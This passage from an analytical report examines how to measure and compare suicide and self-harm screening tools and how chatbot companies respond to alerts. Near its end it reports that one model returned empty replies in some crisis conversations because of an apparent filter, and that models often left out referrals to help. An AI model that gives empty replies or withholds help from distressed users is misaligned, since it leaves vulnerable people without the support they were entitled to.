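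When a group has low recall, the team has to find out whether the scores are wrong for that group. It can take people from the group who scored around 5% and check how many were cases. If 15% were, the scores understate the group's risk, and the team should lower the threshold for that group or recalibrate its scores. If about 5% were, the scores are right, and lowering the threshold would bring more false alarms per extra case found than the service accepts for anyone else, so the team needs a model that better separates cases from non-cases within the group. That usually requires more examples from the group.

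Either check needs enough cases from the group. If a test includes 20 cases and the tool finds 9, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 26% to 66%. A random sample of messages will rarely contain even 20 cases from a small group, so a team has to look for them deliberately and use them only to estimate recall for that group.

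## Choosing the measure to judge and compare tools by

Testing a screening tool produces counts of true positives, false alarms, missed cases and true negatives. Researchers usually reduce these four counts to one number and call the tool with the highest number the best. Most such measures give missed cases a fixed weight relative to false alarms, and the researchers who report them have rarely chosen that weight. A paper can therefore argue that recall should come first, then pick its model with a measure that treats a missed case as only as bad as a few false alarms.

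The broadest guide to these measures is by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, who assessed 32 of them. The final version appeared in The Lancet Digital Health as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Four common measures give these results for settings A and B at 1% prevalence:

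| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 80.2% | 1% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 89.0% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

Setting A scores better on all four measures, but setting B is the better choice if a missed case is as bad as 200 false alarms (a cost ratio, R, of 200).

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

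Accuracy is (TP + TN) / everyone screened. It counts every error once, so its implied R is 1.

Balanced accuracy is (recall + specificity) / 2. It ranks tools exactly as the Youden index does, so it implies the same R, the number of false alarms treated as equal to one missed case. For both measures, R is the number of non-cases per case in the test set. Blum and colleagues used balanced accuracy as their main measure when predicting which users would later write a suicidal post. Only 4% of their test users did, so their implied R was 24, although they never stated one. Their balanced accuracy of 0.73 and recall of 0.71 imply a specificity of 0.75, which makes the classifier better than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody only if R is between about 9 and 60. They describe the task as life-critical, and someone who takes that literally might well choose an R above this range, in which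 case checking on every user would be better than using the classifier.

### F scores

F scores combine precision and recall, and a number β sets how much recall counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, where β is 1, because it penalises a tool that has high precision but very low recall. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* uses F1 as its principal measure, but adds that no single measure is enough for judging a tool in use, because errors have different consequences in its two tasks. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports F0.5, F1 and F2 together, so readers can see whether the ranking changes with β.

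F2 multiplies missed cases by 4 and false alarms by 1, so it looks like a cost ratio of 4. It isn't one, because the true positives are in the formula too. Suppose a service flags an extra group of people and a share q of them are cases. F_β rises only if

q > F_β / (1 + β²)

where F_β is the score before the service adds the group. The right-hand side works like the threshold 1 / (1 + R), so the implied R is (1 + β²) / F_β − 1. For setting A, F2 is 0.46, which gives a threshold of 9.1% and an R of about 10. For a much better tool with an F2 of 0.9, the threshold is 18% and R is 4.6. The better the tool, the fewer false alarms F2 allows for each extra case, although a missed case does as much harm as before.

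Moving from A to B flags another 14,930 people, of whom 0.54% are cases. At R = 200, a group is worth flagging if more than 0.50% of its members are cases, so this one just qualifies. But 0.54% is far below the 9.1% needed to raise F2, which falls from 0.46 to 0.20. The F score would be higher at B only if β were above 12.7, and hardly anyone uses such values. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found 13,531 PubMed records for "F1 score", 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score".

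F scores also depend heavily on prevalence, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Two-Stage Voting*, GPT-5 had an F1 of 70.9% on Reddit posts, half of them suicidal, when it was told to treat subtle signs as enough. Flagging every post would have scored 66.7%. At 1% prevalence, with the same recall and false alarm rate, GPT-5's F1 would be about 2%. LLaMA-3's F1 on the Kent State interviews was also barely above the score for flagging everyone, which is clear only when the two are compared.

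### The areas under two curves

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. Because it depends only on how the scores rank people, it is a poor guide to whether a tool is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though the tool might then flag nobody. They conclude that no value of AUROC makes a model useful.

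Two tests from Assel and Vickers have the same area under the ROC curve, 0.75. One has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and the other has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people are cases and that a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms (R = 9). The errors of the more specific test are then equivalent to 8,000 false alarms, and those of the more sensitive test to 5,000. Much of the curve is also irrelevant when cases are rare. Specificities below 80% take up four-fifths of its horizontal axis, but at 1% prevalence they all produce more than 19,800 false alarms per 100,000 people.

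Some researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall. Software usually estimates it as average precision, adding up over all thresholds from the strictest to the loosest:

average precision = sum of (increase in recall × precision at that threshold)

A tool that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is no better than chance when 30% of the test set has the condition, but impressive when the condition is rare. Supporters of AUPRC say that AUROC makes tools for rare conditions look too good. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC and AUPRC measure different things, and that AUPRC, because it leaves out true negatives, mixes ranking with an unstated judgment about how much missed cases matter compared with false alarms.

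A single area under the curve can also hide which tool is better at the threshold a service will use. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* tuned several models of suicide death in Maryland to maximise AUPRC. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUPRC of 0.667 on hospital records. It was among the best models when precision mattered more and only the top 0.1% of scores raised an alert. Random forests and a simple neural network were better when recall mattered more and the top 10% or more of scores raised an alert.

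### Fixing one error and measuring the other

Recall at a fixed specificity is the share of cases a tool finds when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of non-cases, such as 5%. It allows a fair comparison of two tools on the same data, because both raise the same number of false alarms. It doesn't show whether either tool is worth using, which also depends on prevalence. At 95% specificity, a tool with 90% recall raises about 5.5 false alarms for each case it finds when prevalence is 1%, and about 55 when prevalence is 0.1%.

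Developers who put recall first often set a minimum recall. Van Calster and colleagues say that a minimum of 90%, though it may seem reasonable, has no basis in decision theory because it can imply very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. A team that insists on 95% recall has to choose setting B over setting A whatever its cost ratio, even though at R = 20 it would do better not to screen at all.

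Recall alone also makes small differences look large. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* reports that its combined system missed 1.9% of posts from the suicidal ideation category, against 32.5% for a language model without further training, a 17.6-fold reduction. But a specialised classifier on its own missed 2.0%, and the combined system caught just 3 more posts out of 2,000 than that classifier, a difference the paper reports as non-significant.

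The number of false alarms per extra case found is easier to act on:

(false alarms of the more sensitive tool − false alarms of the other) / (cases found by the more sensitive tool − cases found by the other)

For settings A and B this is 186, which a team can compare directly with its cost ratio. But it compares two tools only with each other, and it becomes unstable when they differ by a handful of cases, because a few people more or fewer in the denominator can change it severalfold.

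### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the cost ratio into the measure itself. It starts from the total cost that a tool saves compared with flagging nobody:

(TP + FN) × R − (FN × R + FP) = TP × R − FP

Dividing by R and by the number of people screened, N, gives

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × (1 / R)

Most papers write 1 / R as p / (1 − p), where p is the threshold probability. The two are equal because p = 1 / (1 + R).

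| | Net benefit, R = 20 | Net benefit, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Setting A | 0.0065 | 0.00875 |
| Setting B | −0.0001 | 0.00881 |
| Flag everybody | −0.0395 | 0.00505 |

Net benefit is measured in true cases found per person screened. At R = 20, setting A is worth as much as finding about 650 cases per 100,000 people with no false alarms. At R = 200, setting B's net benefit is higher by about six cases per 100,000. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, advise choosing the option with the highest net benefit without worrying much about the size of the gap. That advice is sound when the inputs are certain, but here the order reverses if R is 180 instead of 200, and few teams know R that precisely.

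Net benefit can also include the harm of screening itself. Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests someone would accept, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. They then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. They had expensive scans in mind, but the method also suits software that reads private messages. If a community would accept having 1,000 people's messages read to find one case, it would subtract 0.001, which leaves setting A with a net benefit of 0.0055 for R = 20. If it would accept only 100, it would subtract 0.01, and at 1% prevalence even a perfect tool would have no net benefit.

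The test set must have a realistic prevalence, or the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a team tests both settings on data in which 30% of people are cases, again with R = 20. Net benefit is then 0.287 for setting B, 0.268 for setting A and 0.265 for flagging everybody. The team would choose setting B, even though it is worse than no screening at 1% prevalence. Giving the non-cases extra weight corrects this error.

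### Decision curves

Teams that can't agree on a single cost ratio can use a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. For each threshold, the analyst flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds it, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. The graph also has a line for flagging nobody, which is flat at zero, and a line for flagging everybody. The second line starts at the prevalence when the threshold is zero, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence.

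A tool is useful only where its curve is above both lines. If a service has just the two fixed settings, the best choice for each threshold is:

| Threshold probability | Cost ratio | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025% | Above 3,960 | Flag everybody |
| 0.025% to 0.54% | 186 to 3,960 | Setting B |
| 0.54% to 15.4% | 5.5 to 186 | Setting A |
| Above 15.4% | Below 5.5 | Flag nobody |

Vickers and colleagues use an invented blood marker to show why the simple policies matter. It flags 72 of 100 men, including 22 of the 25 with aggressive prostate cancer, a recall of 88%. For a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer, net benefit is 16.4% if only the flagged men have a biopsy and 16.7% if every man does. Despite its high recall, the marker isn't useful to that doctor, but it would be to one who wanted at least a 20% chance of cancer before a biopsy.

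A poorly calibrated model also scores worse on a decision curve, because the analyst applies the threshold that R implies even if another would work better. Expected cost, a related measure, is instead calculated at the threshold that minimises it. Van Calster and colleagues calculated both for ADNEX, a model of ovarian cancer risk. At R = 9 the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but expected cost in their data was lowest at 6%, because ADNEX underestimated the risk. A service that picks its threshold by lowest expected cost, as Cerebral did, should therefore check calibration separately.

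### The argument over F scores

Assel and Vickers tested F scores on a case where high recall is clearly the right priority. In their example, 20% of patients have a dangerous cancer, and most doctors would do a biopsy when a patient's risk of having it is 5% to 10%.

| Test | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.111 |
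| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.151 |

F1 is highest for the test with the lowest net benefit. F2 ranks the extremely sensitive test first, but wrongly ranks the sensitive test above the highly sensitive one. F3 ranks the tests correctly at 20% prevalence, but at 12.5% it is highest for the extremely sensitive test, which at a 10% threshold would need 11 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, more than the doctors would accept. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can sensibly choose β in advance, because a small change in prevalence can make the choice wrong.

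Their argument is partly circular. They define the right order by how many extra biopsies a doctor would accept to find one more cancer. Net benefit uses the same trade-off, so it was bound to give the right order. Vickers also introduced decision curves, which plot net benefit, with Elkin in 2006. But their definition is hard to reject for anyone who believes that avoiding one missed case is worth some number of false alarms, as people who put recall first do.

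One criticism of F1 fits mental health screening poorly. The criticism is that F1 agreed with net benefit only when prevalence was below the threshold, where doctors would rarely use a test. Screening messages for suicidal thoughts is usually in that range, since 1% prevalence is below the 4.8% threshold for R = 20. At that ratio, F1, F2 and net benefit all favour setting A. F scores are most likely to mislead when a service weights missed cases very heavily relative to false alarms.

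Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 on two grounds. First, it is "improper" at most thresholds a clinician would use, meaning that some wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the right ones. Second, it ignores true negatives, and so mixes statistical performance with usefulness without stating how bad each kind of error is. Of the 32 measures, only F1 failed on both grounds. When they recalibrated ADNEX to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, its accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The recalibrated model flagged more women, which is appropriate at a 10% threshold but lowers the score on a measure that treats a miss as only as bad as a few false alarms.

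Supporters of F scores argue that accuracy and AUROC can be misleading. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* gives the example of a prenatal screening study in which nearly all pregnancies were unaffected, so standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy, but net benefit also avoids the problem, and its weighting of missed cases against false alarms is explicit.

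Another defence of F1 is that it becomes easy to interpret when converted to F*, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). F* is 15% for setting A and 5% for setting B. Assel and Vickers doubt that this helps clinicians, and the conversion can't change any ranking, because F* always rises and falls with F1.

The best argument for F scores may be that true negatives are sometimes hard to count. In a chat log, the number of harmless items depends on whether one counts messages, sentences or conversations. Van Calster and colleagues accept this point for finding lesions in medical images. But TP − FP / R ranks tools in the same order as net benefit without a count of true negatives, so a team can drop N and keep the cost ratio R. The team needs the count only to compare a tool with flagging everything.

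### Measures that charge for delay

The measures so far ignore when an alert arrives. eRisk, a yearly research competition that began in 2017, tries to include it. Systems read a Reddit user's writings in order and decide after each release whether to raise an alert, which they can't withdraw. The competition's early risk detection error, ERDE, is the average of these costs over all users:

- a missed case costs 1
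- a false alarm costs c, which is less than 1
- a true case flagged after k writings costs 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)), where o is a deadline, usually 5 or 50
- a non-case with no alert costs nothing

*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains that the organisers set c, the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed case, to the share of depressed users in the first test set. That share was 52/401, or about 0.13, so a missed case counts as much as 7.7 false alarms. This ratio doesn't reflect any judgement of harm, and it would be 100 if depressed users made up 1% of the test set. Leaving delay aside, the measure is almost the same as balanced accuracy.

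This choice also makes flagging everyone and flagging no one look about equally good. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that several systems flagged almost every user and had an ERDE of 0.10 with the deadline at 50, while a system that found about one of the 102 depressed users had an ERDE of 0.11.

The delay penalty rises from almost zero to almost its maximum within a few writings of the deadline. With a deadline of 50, an alert after 47 writings gets a penalty of 0.05 and one after 53 gets 0.95. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains that the measure treats late detection as no detection because the delay can have serious consequences. That may suit a suicidal crisis, but depression is usually still treatable months later. The deadline is also set in writings, not days. Depressed users in the 2025 test set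 took part in about 398 discussion threads over 1,695 days on average, so 50 threads would take roughly seven months.

Parapar and colleagues, who run the competition, list faults of their own. The penalty rises too fast, a perfect system does not score exactly zero, and the result is hard to interpret. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) proposed measuring delay as a percentage of each user's writings, but a service can't know how much a user will eventually write. Since 2019, eRisk has also reported a latency-weighted F score:

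F_latency = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

The penalty for late detection in latency-weighted F1 grows gradually, reaching one half after about 142 writings. The measure keeps F1's hidden weighting of missed cases against false alarms. Because it uses the median delay, a system can also find almost half of its true cases very late without lowering its score.

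The choice of measure changes which system ranks best. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes five submitted versions of a depression detector, three of which use a small network to decide when to alert. The version with the highest F1, 0.73, had the worst ERDE, 0.09 (lower is better). The two versions with the lowest ERDE, 0.07, had recalls of 65% and 66%, against 71% for a version with a fixed threshold.

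Chiu's validation results have a more serious problem. Among 179 users, the fixed threshold found all 20 who were depressed and raised 17 false alarms. The learned rule missed 3 and raised 16. Chiu reports a slightly better ERDE for the learned rule, 0.0267 against 0.0274. But with the paper's own penalties, 3 misses and 16 false alarms give an ERDE of at least 0.0283 before any penalty for delay, so the reported advantage can't be right. A team that cared about recall would keep the fixed threshold.

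### A framework for opioid misuse

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, try to build clinical priorities into the measure. The three classifiers in their example use American survey answers to predict whether someone has ever misused prescription opioids. All three combine decision trees, and two are the same model at different thresholds.

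| | Cases found (of 226) | False alarms (of 1,711) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged trees, threshold 0.50 | 87 | 119 | 0.40 |
| RUSBoost | 108 | 170 | 0.43 |
| Bagged trees, threshold 0.33 | 116 | 207 | 0.42 |

They propose four composite scores. The main one is

α₁ × AUC + α₂ × recall + α₃ × specificity

with weights that add up to 1. For screening, they give recall 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Another score blends precision, negative predictive value and F1, and the remaining two start from balanced accuracy. The weights are meant to come from clinicians, but Washton and Toma invented the five experts in their demonstration, as they openly state.

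The weights are harder to interpret than a cost ratio. Washton and Toma's main score uses balanced accuracy in place of AUC, so it reduces to a weighted sum of recall and specificity. Their screening weights imply an R of about 18. Their "specificity priority" weights imply an R of 3.2, which still counts a miss as worse than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the same weights would imply an R of 42. An expert asked to rate the importance of specificity is unlikely to know what R the resulting weights imply.

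The cost analysis in the same paper is more useful because it shows the cost ratios (R) at which the best model changes. The bagged trees at a threshold of 0.50 have the lowest cost up to R = 2.4, RUSBoost has the lowest from there to 4.6, and the bagged trees at 0.33 have the lowest from 4.6 to about 14. Above that, flagging everybody costs less than using any of the three. Washton and Toma say that the 0.33 threshold becomes the best choice when R is above about 3, but at that point it only overtakes the 0.50 threshold, and RUSBoost still costs less. They chose the 0.33 threshold by maximising F1, a measure they criticise for ignoring clinical consequences.

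Two of their analyses disagree when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cost analysis favours the 0.33 threshold, and the analysis of expected utility favours 0.50. The likely reason is that the utility analysis also gives value to correct results. The ratio that matters is then

(value of a true positive − value of a miss) / (value of a true negative − value of a false alarm)

If a correct result is worth 1, a false alarm −0.1 and a miss −1, then a false alarm is 1.1 worse than a correct result and a miss is 2 worse. A miss is therefore only about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, not ten times. A team that uses utilities should calculate this ratio before comparing tools.

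### What a report on a high-recall tool should state

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases. If the developers put recall first, readers also need:

- what counts as a case, who judged it, and whether the tool scores posts, conversations or people
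- the four counts at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals for recall and specificity, overall and by group
- the prevalence in the test and in the place where the tool will run, with precision and alerts per 1,000 people recalculated for the latter
- the cost ratio, who chose it, and what response to an alert they had in mind
- net benefit at that ratio and over a plausible range, compared with flagging everybody, flagging nobody and the service's current method
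- the false alarms added for each extra case, compared with the next stricter threshold
- how many unflagged texts people read to look for missed cases, and how many they found

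## Deciding what happens after an alert

An alert can lead to responses ranging from showing a helpline number to sending police to the user's home, and each response needs its own threshold. A service can set a low threshold for gentle steps the user can ignore, and a higher one, followed by human review, for steps that involve other people. Chatbots are well suited to studying this staged response because they can show a message within seconds.

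### Alerts at the scale of a chatbot

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It wrote in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", but gave neither the recall nor the number of false positives. The figures below are therefore illustrative. They assume 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million show such signs, and a detector with 90% recall.

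| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| People with signs flagged | 1.08 million | 1.08 million |
| People with signs missed | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| False alarms per week | 7.99 million | 0.80 million |
| Precision | 12% | 57% |
| Reviewers needed to read every alert | 25,200 | 5,200 |

The last row is based on five minutes per alert and 30 hours of reading a week for each reviewer. Both detectors find the same people, but the first needs 20,000 more staff. A team of 100 could read 36,000 alerts a week. Even if all of them were correct, the team would reach only 3% of the 1.2 million.

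At a weekly specificity of 99.9%, and assuming weeks are independent, about 5% of users who never show signs would set off at least one alert in a year. At 99%, about 41% would. In practice, the same people would set off alerts repeatedly, such as novelists and nurses who write about suicide for work.

The 0.15% estimate may include false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and it doesn't say whether it corrected this one for the detector's errors. If 0.15% were the share of users flagged by a detector with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, and the true share would be 0.056%, or about 450,000 people instead of 1.2 million.

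### Two thresholds for one detector

The two columns in the table describe two different detectors. A company that only raises the threshold of the first one will lose recall. If the scores of people with and without signs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with 90% recall at 99% specificity will behave roughly like this:

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | People with signs flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
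|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 99% | 1,080,000 | 7,990,000 | 12% |
| Middle | 70% | 99.9% | 840,000 | 799,000 | 51% |
| High | 46% | 99.99% | 552,000 | 80,000 | 87% |

If the company's only response were to message a relative or friend, the low threshold would needlessly alarm the relatives or friends of eight million people, while the high threshold would leave 648,000 people who show signs without any response.

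The company can show a helpline banner at the low threshold and consider contacting someone only at the high one. The 528,000 people who fall between the two thresholds see a helpline number, and the eight million false alarms each take up a few seconds of the recipient's time. Reviewers can then remove most of the remaining errors. If they confirm 95% of the true cases and wrongly pass 10% of the others, the company sends 524,000 justified messages and 8,000 unjustified ones.

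That is a large improvement, but the second step again trades recall for precision. The company could truthfully advertise a recall of 90%, yet someone is contacted on behalf of only 44% of the people with signs. Reviewers can't recover the missed cases, because they never see anyone who scored below the high threshold.

Weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm would often favour a lower threshold for contact too. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one would flag another 288,000 people with signs and 719,000 without, or 2.5 false alarms for each extra case, before reviewers reject any. A company that considers missing one person as bad as sending 20 needless messages should make that move, but it would need about 4,550 reviewers instead of 1,750. A company that stays at the high threshold may therefore do so because it has too few reviewers. If so, it should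 disclose this, because the reason affects how others should judge its recall.

The banner also has to help some of the people who see it. If one in 200 people with signs contacts a helpline because of it, the low threshold produces 5,400 extra contacts a week. At ten seconds each, the people who didn't need the banner spend about 22,000 hours reading it, or about four hours per extra contact, which most people would accept. If the banner prompts nobody to seek help, its cost ratio is zero, and showing it to more people only raises the reported recall.

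### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which it launched in May 2026, is the most fully documented example of the stricter step. OpenAI's launch post and the help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe this sequence:

1. An adult with a personal account names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
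3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

The message gives no details of the conversation, and it tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

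The order of steps 3 and 4 is unusual because the user learns of the alert before any person has checked it. OpenAI says that reviewers never see a conversation unless the user has received this warning. This protects people from secret reports, one of the main complaints about Samaritans Radar. Reviewers can still prevent a mistaken message to the contact, but by then the user has already been warned, so the precision of the warning is that of the software alone.

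The warning may also change what people write. Someone who doesn't want their contact to know can stop talking about suicide or remove the contact in the settings. Someone else may follow the suggestion and call the contact before a reviewer opens the conversation, which is better than anything the message could achieve. OpenAI has not said how often either happens.

Because the feature is optional, its recall across all users can't exceed the share of people at risk who have set it up. In the illustrative example, the detector and the reviewers together find 44% of people with signs. If 10% of people at risk have named a contact and 70% of contacts check in promptly, the feature leads to a prompt check-in for about 3% of people at risk. It leaves out people with nobody to name, and they may be among those most in need.

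Low enrolment does make the review feasible. If 10% of users had signed up, the high threshold would produce about 63,000 alerts a week, which around 175 reviewers could read. To meet the one-hour target, about 31 of them would have to be on duty around the clock, with more at busy times.

What counts as a case is somewhat unclear. OpenAI's launch post described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its help page describes it as talk of suicide. If reviewers follow the help page, people who injure themselves without wanting to die fall outside the feature, and a high recall for suicidal users would not show how many of them it misses.

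OpenAI tells users not to rely on Trusted Contact as an emergency service, since the contact may be asleep or out of reach. The company has been cautious about contacting the emergency services itself. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that reviewers could refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to contact the emergency services about teenagers.

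### What other companies publish

Anthropic responds to an alert only with a gentle step, a banner with helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan. According to the company's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude decides when to show the banner. Anthropic accepts that some people will see it without needing it, because it would rather do that than miss someone who does. The system then waits about two hours before showing the banner again. This pause limits the annoyance to a user who is writing a sad story, but a second, more serious message within those two hours brings no new banner.

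The detector is also meant to flag more than people at risk. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it responds to users who want to help someone else in distress, and to fiction that centres on suicide. Counting those users as false alarms would make its precision look poor, although the company meant to reach them. A banner about helplines may well help someone worried about a friend, but the same detector would be a bad basis for contacting relatives. A company that wants to add such a step may need a new definition of a case as well as a higher threshold.

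*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of gentle response in Gemini, Google's chatbot. When a conversation suggests a need for mental health information, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". When there are signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a simpler panel from which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised helplines $30 million over three years to increase their capacity. Helplines need the money because a low threshold moves work from the company to them. If 1% of the nine million people flagged at the low threshold contacted a helpline, helplines would receive about 90,000 more contacts a week.

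Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. While Meta improves its detector, a person reviews every flagged chat before Meta alerts the parents. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parents anyway.

The rule for unclear cases largely determines what the review achieves. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flagged chats, of which 30 clearly show a risk, 40 are ambiguous and 30 are clearly harmless. If a quarter of the ambiguous ones are real, there are 40 true cases. Under Meta's rule, which is to alert parents in ambiguous cases, parents receive 70 alerts, 40 of them correct. Under the opposite rule, they receive 30 alerts, all correct, and ten children are missed. Meta's rule therefore produces three needless alerts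 for each extra child found. That seems worthwhile if an alert leads to a calm conversation, but less so if the parents would react badly, and reviewers usually can't tell from a chat how parents will react.

Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when a user of any age seems at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide last year. It doesn't say how many of those people turned out to be in danger.

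Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, announced in December 2024 a pop-up that directs some users to the national suicide lifeline when the software detects references to suicide or self-harm (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024).

None of these accounts gives the detector's recall or precision, how often reviewers reject its flags, or how many unflagged conversations anyone has read. The companies publish other figures that could easily be confused with these. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its latest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages with a clear risk, and that two of them responded appropriately in 86% and 78% of longer conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a score of 0.933 on difficult tests about self-harm intent. Both sets of figures measure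 the model's replies, which can be appropriate or poor whether or not the banner appears.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to catch signs that build up slowly. The company keeps "safety summaries", short notes about earlier worrying conversations, for a limited time. Better use of context increased safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the gain across separate conversations was 39%. These tests favour hard cases, and the company doesn't say how many harmless users have such a note.

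The audit of the Ash chatbot showed that publishing detection rates is possible. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic could each have clinicians read a larger random sample of conversations, subject to their privacy rules.

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A chatbot may recognise a crisis and still give little help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, tested how well 25 language models responded in 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and finalised a list of about ten things a good reply should do, such as acknowledging a possible suicide attempt or giving the number of a particular crisis service. A language model drafted the lists, and the clinicians rewrote nearly nine-tenths of the draft items and added many more.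 Three language models then marked the replies, and their marks agreed with those of clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other.

In 36,337 conversations, the reply met every requirement for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of those, it then missed at least one of the actions the clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help. It would be easy to read this as the share of people who received no referral, but that share is much smaller:

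| Among conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one specified action | 35.3% |
| Took none of the specified actions in the final reply | 22.0% |
| Offered no route to human help in the final reply | about 6% |
| Offered no route to human help at any point | about 2% |

The last two rows are estimates based on 200 of the conversations that had missed an action. Rein and colleagues found that 18% of these included no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% included none in any reply. The estimates assume that every conversation with all the specified actions did include a route. Most of the conversations that missed an action therefore gave incomplete or general advice, such as telling someone to talk to a professional when the situation called for a crisis line.

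The table shows that recognising a crisis doesn't always lead to the right help. If a chatbot recognises 90% of people in crisis, about 84% receive some route to human help in the final reply, but only about 58% receive everything the clinicians wanted. Lowering the detection threshold can't close that gap, because the model had already recognised these people. The strongest model missed an action in 15.9% of the conversations it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%.

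Changing the models' standards might help more. Rein and colleagues showed models their own failed replies alongside better ones. In most cases, a model could identify the reply that met a requirement when shown the requirement, but did not prefer that reply otherwise. When the missing item concerned referral to help, the model gave reasons for leaving it out in 39% of its written explanations. Some of those reasons may be good, since clinicians disagree about how much to put in a reply to a frightened person.

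The models also scored about the same whether the user was thinking about suicide, planning it or already acting on it (0.700 to 0.719 out of 1). If a chatbot's replies don't improve as the danger grows, the company has to build a staged response outside the model, as OpenAI and Meta have done.

Responding badly to an alert can be worse than not responding. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of test conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34% of the conversations about escalating agitation, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and users of the ordinary app may never encounter it. But it is an example of a detector that triggers a harmful response in the wrong cases. A test that counted refusals as safe would have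 counted these empty replies as safe too.

The strictest steps after an alert depend on judging whether danger is imminent, which is difficult. One of the researchers checked 20 conversations that a language model had coded. The researcher agreed with the model's coding of whether the user had received any route to help in 19 conversations, but with its coding of whether the risk was imminent in only 14. In the other six, the researcher judged the risk imminent and the model had not coded it as imminent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a system that sends only "imminent" cases to reviewers could miss many that a person would have recognised.

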